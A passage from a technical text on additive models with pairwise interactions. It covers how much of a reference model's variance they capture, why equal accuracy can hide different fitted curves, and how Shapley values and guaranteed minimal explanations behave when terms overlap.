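An analyst who has a more flexible reference model can measure how much of it the additive model's terms could represent. Let F be the reference model's prediction, S the set of selected pairs, and a any sum of a constant, main effects and surfaces for the pairs in S. The share of the reference model's variance that such a sum can hold is

$$R_S^2 = 1 - \frac{\min_a E[(F-a)^2]}{\mathrm{Var}(F)}$$

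If the lamp's switches are independent and fair, the share is 2/3 without the pair and 1 with it. Selbæk and Hammer (2026) study the version without pairs in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*. They prove that when features are independent, the sum of the partial dependence curves is the best additive summary, and they note that the result extends to pairs.

A lamp that lights only when three independent switches are all on, with each switch equally likely to be on or off, illustrates the extended measure. The variance of the lamp's state splits into seven equal parts, one for each of the three main effects, the three pairwise interactions and the single three-way interaction.

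| Terms allowed | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Main effects | 43% |
| Main effects and one pair | 57% |
| Main effects and all three pairs | 86% |
| Everything | 100% |

If an analyst selected one pair, the selection left out the 29 points between the second and third rows. No model limited to pairs can capture the last 14 points. These two gaps need different remedies, so a single figure for the missing share is not enough.

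When features are correlated, the sum of partial dependence curves is no longer the best summary. For the product of two correlated standard normal features, the curves are flat and explain nothing, although main effects can absorb much of such a product. On real data, Selbæk and Hammer found that other explanation methods beat the sum of the curves, the supposed maximum, in 48% of comparisons. It is safer to fit the additive terms directly to the reference model's predictions and compute the share they explain on new cases. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (2024) defines a pure interaction between two groups of features as what remains after the same kind of fit.

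Ferrere and colleagues estimated the share for several kinds of model on six datasets. Main effects, together with pairs where they included them, always reproduced more than 80% of the variance. On the census income data, main effects alone reproduced 91% of a boosted-tree model's variance. These figures probably understate how much variance such terms can reproduce. One of the models, a neural network trained on the California housing data, had no interactions, but the method recovered only 94% of its variance with main effects, so the missing 6% must be estimation error.

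The scale of the predictions can make the additive share meaningless. Some tree ensembles predict probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, whose log odds are infinite, so the analyst has to cap them. On one of Selbæk and Hammer's datasets, the model gave such predictions for 60% of the cases, and the additive share came out at −2.11 purely because of where they had set the cap.

### Why similar accuracy proves little

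Two models can be almost equally accurate and still differ greatly in what they compute. In Selbæk and Hammer's study, the sum of partial dependence curves had a mean AUC of 0.890 on the classification tasks, compared with 0.917 for the flexible models it summarised. Across all 13 datasets, including the regression tasks, it reproduced only 70% of the variance in those models' predictions.

Enouen and Liu (2025) propose in *INSTASHAP* that an additive model be trained to check Shapley values, a popular way of dividing a prediction among the features. They argue that the Shapley values are generally trustworthy if the additive model matches the black box's accuracy or reproduces its predictions. Comparing predictions is the better test, because two equally accurate models can make errors on different inputs.

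Even if the predictions match, the terms may be wrong. In the lamp example, adding the useless feature x₃ to the model without the pair raises the explained variance from 67% to 88%. An analyst who judged the model by its accuracy would keep x₃ and might see little reason to look for a missing pair.

Chang and colleagues found similar ambiguity among models with no pairs. The table shows some of the algorithms they compared. For the last column, they replaced the outcomes in six real datasets with outcomes from known additive models, so they could check each fitted curve. They scored the worst algorithm 0 and the best 100 for each kind of known model. The column shows each algorithm's lowest score on each dataset, averaged over the six datasets.

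| Algorithm | Mean AUC on ten real datasets | Worst-case score for recovering the curves |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted one-split trees | 0.866 | 52 |
| EBM | 0.866 | 38 |
| Smooth splines | 0.865 | 35 |
| Fused lasso (flat steps) | 0.864 | 54 |
| EBM that always picks the best feature next | 0.862 | 23 |

The first four are practically tied on accuracy, and the least accurate of them recovered the curves best. The scores are relative, so a score of 54 does not mean that 54% of a curve was right.

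On the Florida defendants' records, two of these models disagreed about race, and two also disagreed about length of stay. One showed no effect, while the other showed risk rising steeply as stays got longer. The EBM that picks the best feature at each step gave race and sex little or no effect, but Chang and colleagues warn that their influence can be hidden in correlated features in such a model. This EBM also performed worse for small groups on the Adult census data. Its loss was 5% higher than the ordinary EBM's overall, and 19% higher for the 271 people in the smallest racial category.

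Another disagreement can be traced to an intensive-care dataset in which someone had filled in missing values of an oxygen measurement with the average, 332. Doctors rarely take this measurement in healthier patients, so the risk of death drops sharply at exactly 332. The EBM showed the drop, but the spline smoothed it away and so underestimated the risk of patients with nearby values. Both models had the same list of terms, so selecting pairs could not have settled which graph to believe.

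A Rashomon set is a collection of different models with near-optimal accuracy. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) notes that some additive models in these sets use few features with complicated curves, while others use more features with simpler curves. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) describes an algorithm that computes Rashomon sets for additive models and counts the different combinations of features they use. An analyst can use the set to check which conclusions hold across its models. If age and cancer interact in every near-best model, that is much stronger evidence than a strong interaction in the single best one, though all the models could still share a mistake.

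### Explaining a single prediction

An additive model gives a short list of contributions for each case, but the list is harder to interpret when terms overlap. Enouen and Liu show that Shapley values divide every interaction equally among its features. In version C of the lamp, with x₁ on and x₂ off, x₁ gets its main effect of +0.25 plus half of the pair's −0.25, or +0.125. But flipping x₁ changes nothing while x₂ is off, so listing the pair as a separate contribution is less misleading.

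Correlation also makes the model harder to read. Enouen and Liu build their decomposition from conditional averages, so for the plain sum x₁ + x₂, with standard normal features correlated at 0.5, it gives curves of 1.5x₁ and 1.5x₂ and a pair term of −0.5(x₁ + x₂). They call this kind of interaction redundancy because it reflects information the features share. Purification would give the curves x₁ and x₂ and no pair term, so a reader needs to know which decomposition the software used.

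A stricter kind of explanation is a set of features whose values guarantee the decision, whatever values the other features take. The smallest such set is easy to find in some models without interactions. Suppose a loan model approves applicants with a positive score, and one applicant scores +1.0. Changing income could lower the score by at most 0.9, debt by 0.6 and age by 0.3. If income stays fixed, debt and age together can lower the score by at most 0.9, so the applicant's income alone guarantees approval.

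Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, prove that this method is fast for any model of single-feature terms if each feature has a short list of possible values, and also fast for smooth splines of continuous features. If the terms are neural networks of continuous features, even checking a proposed explanation is computationally hard. Dividing features into intervals, as an EBM does, therefore makes explanations easier to compute as well as to draw. They also show that when features have short lists of possible values, exact Shapley values are easy to compute for the score but still hard for the yes-or-no decision, which favours explaining the score.

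Interactions make the search for the smallest set much harder. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, prove that there is a fixed number of features per term at which the problem is already as hard as for unrestricted neural networks. The theorem doesn't establish whether pairs are enough to cause this. The difficulty is that a feature must have the same value in every term that contains it. In their example, x₁ and x₃ stay fixed while x₂ may change:

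| x₂ | Term for x₁ and x₂ | Term for x₂ and x₃ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | +3 | +1 |
| 1 | +3 | −2 | +1 |

The total is positive either way, so x₁ and x₃ guarantee the decision. A program that found the worst value of each term separately would get −2 twice, a total of −4, and would incorrectly report that x₂ matters too.

Refaeli and colleagues offer two ways around this. The first accepts the separate worst cases. The program bounds how far each term could move the score against the decision, then finds the smallest set of fixed features that keeps the total loss below the current margin. This method sometimes includes an unnecessary feature, but its guarantee always holds.

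The second approach merges all terms that share features into groups and treats each group as one term. It finds the smallest explanation exactly and is practical if the groups are small. Ten pairs with no features in common make ten groups of two features, while ten pairs that all contain age make one group of 11. This is a reason for an analyst who needs guaranteed explanations to prefer pairs that don't overlap.

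Both methods were compared on nine datasets, with only small changes to the features allowed, against two procedures that drop one feature at a time as long as the guarantee holds. The first method was usually much faster but gave the shortest explanations on only four datasets, while the second did so on all nine. On a set of credit applications, the second method's explanations used 21% of the features on average, compared with 55% and 62% for the other procedures. The models with small groups were less accurate than those with every pair on only two of the nine datasets, so limiting the overlap rarely reduced accuracy. These proofs concern the model's decision, and they hold even if one of its terms is spurious.

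### What to state in a report

Someone who sees only the graphs cannot tell whether a missing pair lost the competition or never entered it. A report of the model should therefore state:

- The candidate set, including the form of the terms, the largest number of features per term, and any pairs that someone added or barred by hand. For the pneumonia model, this could be as short as "all 1,035 pairs of the 46 features, as free surfaces, and no triples".
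- The cutoff rule and the number of pairs it let in. If the software's default set the number, the report should give the version.
- The scale on which the terms add up, and the distribution of cases behind any purification.
- The near-ties that the procedure rejected, with their scores. These include the pairs just below the cutoff and any rival that could replace a selected pair with almost no loss of accuracy.
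- The remaining gap to a named reference model on new cases, measured as a share of the variance in its predictions. Giving the share for all possible pairs as well shows how much of that gap a longer list could close.
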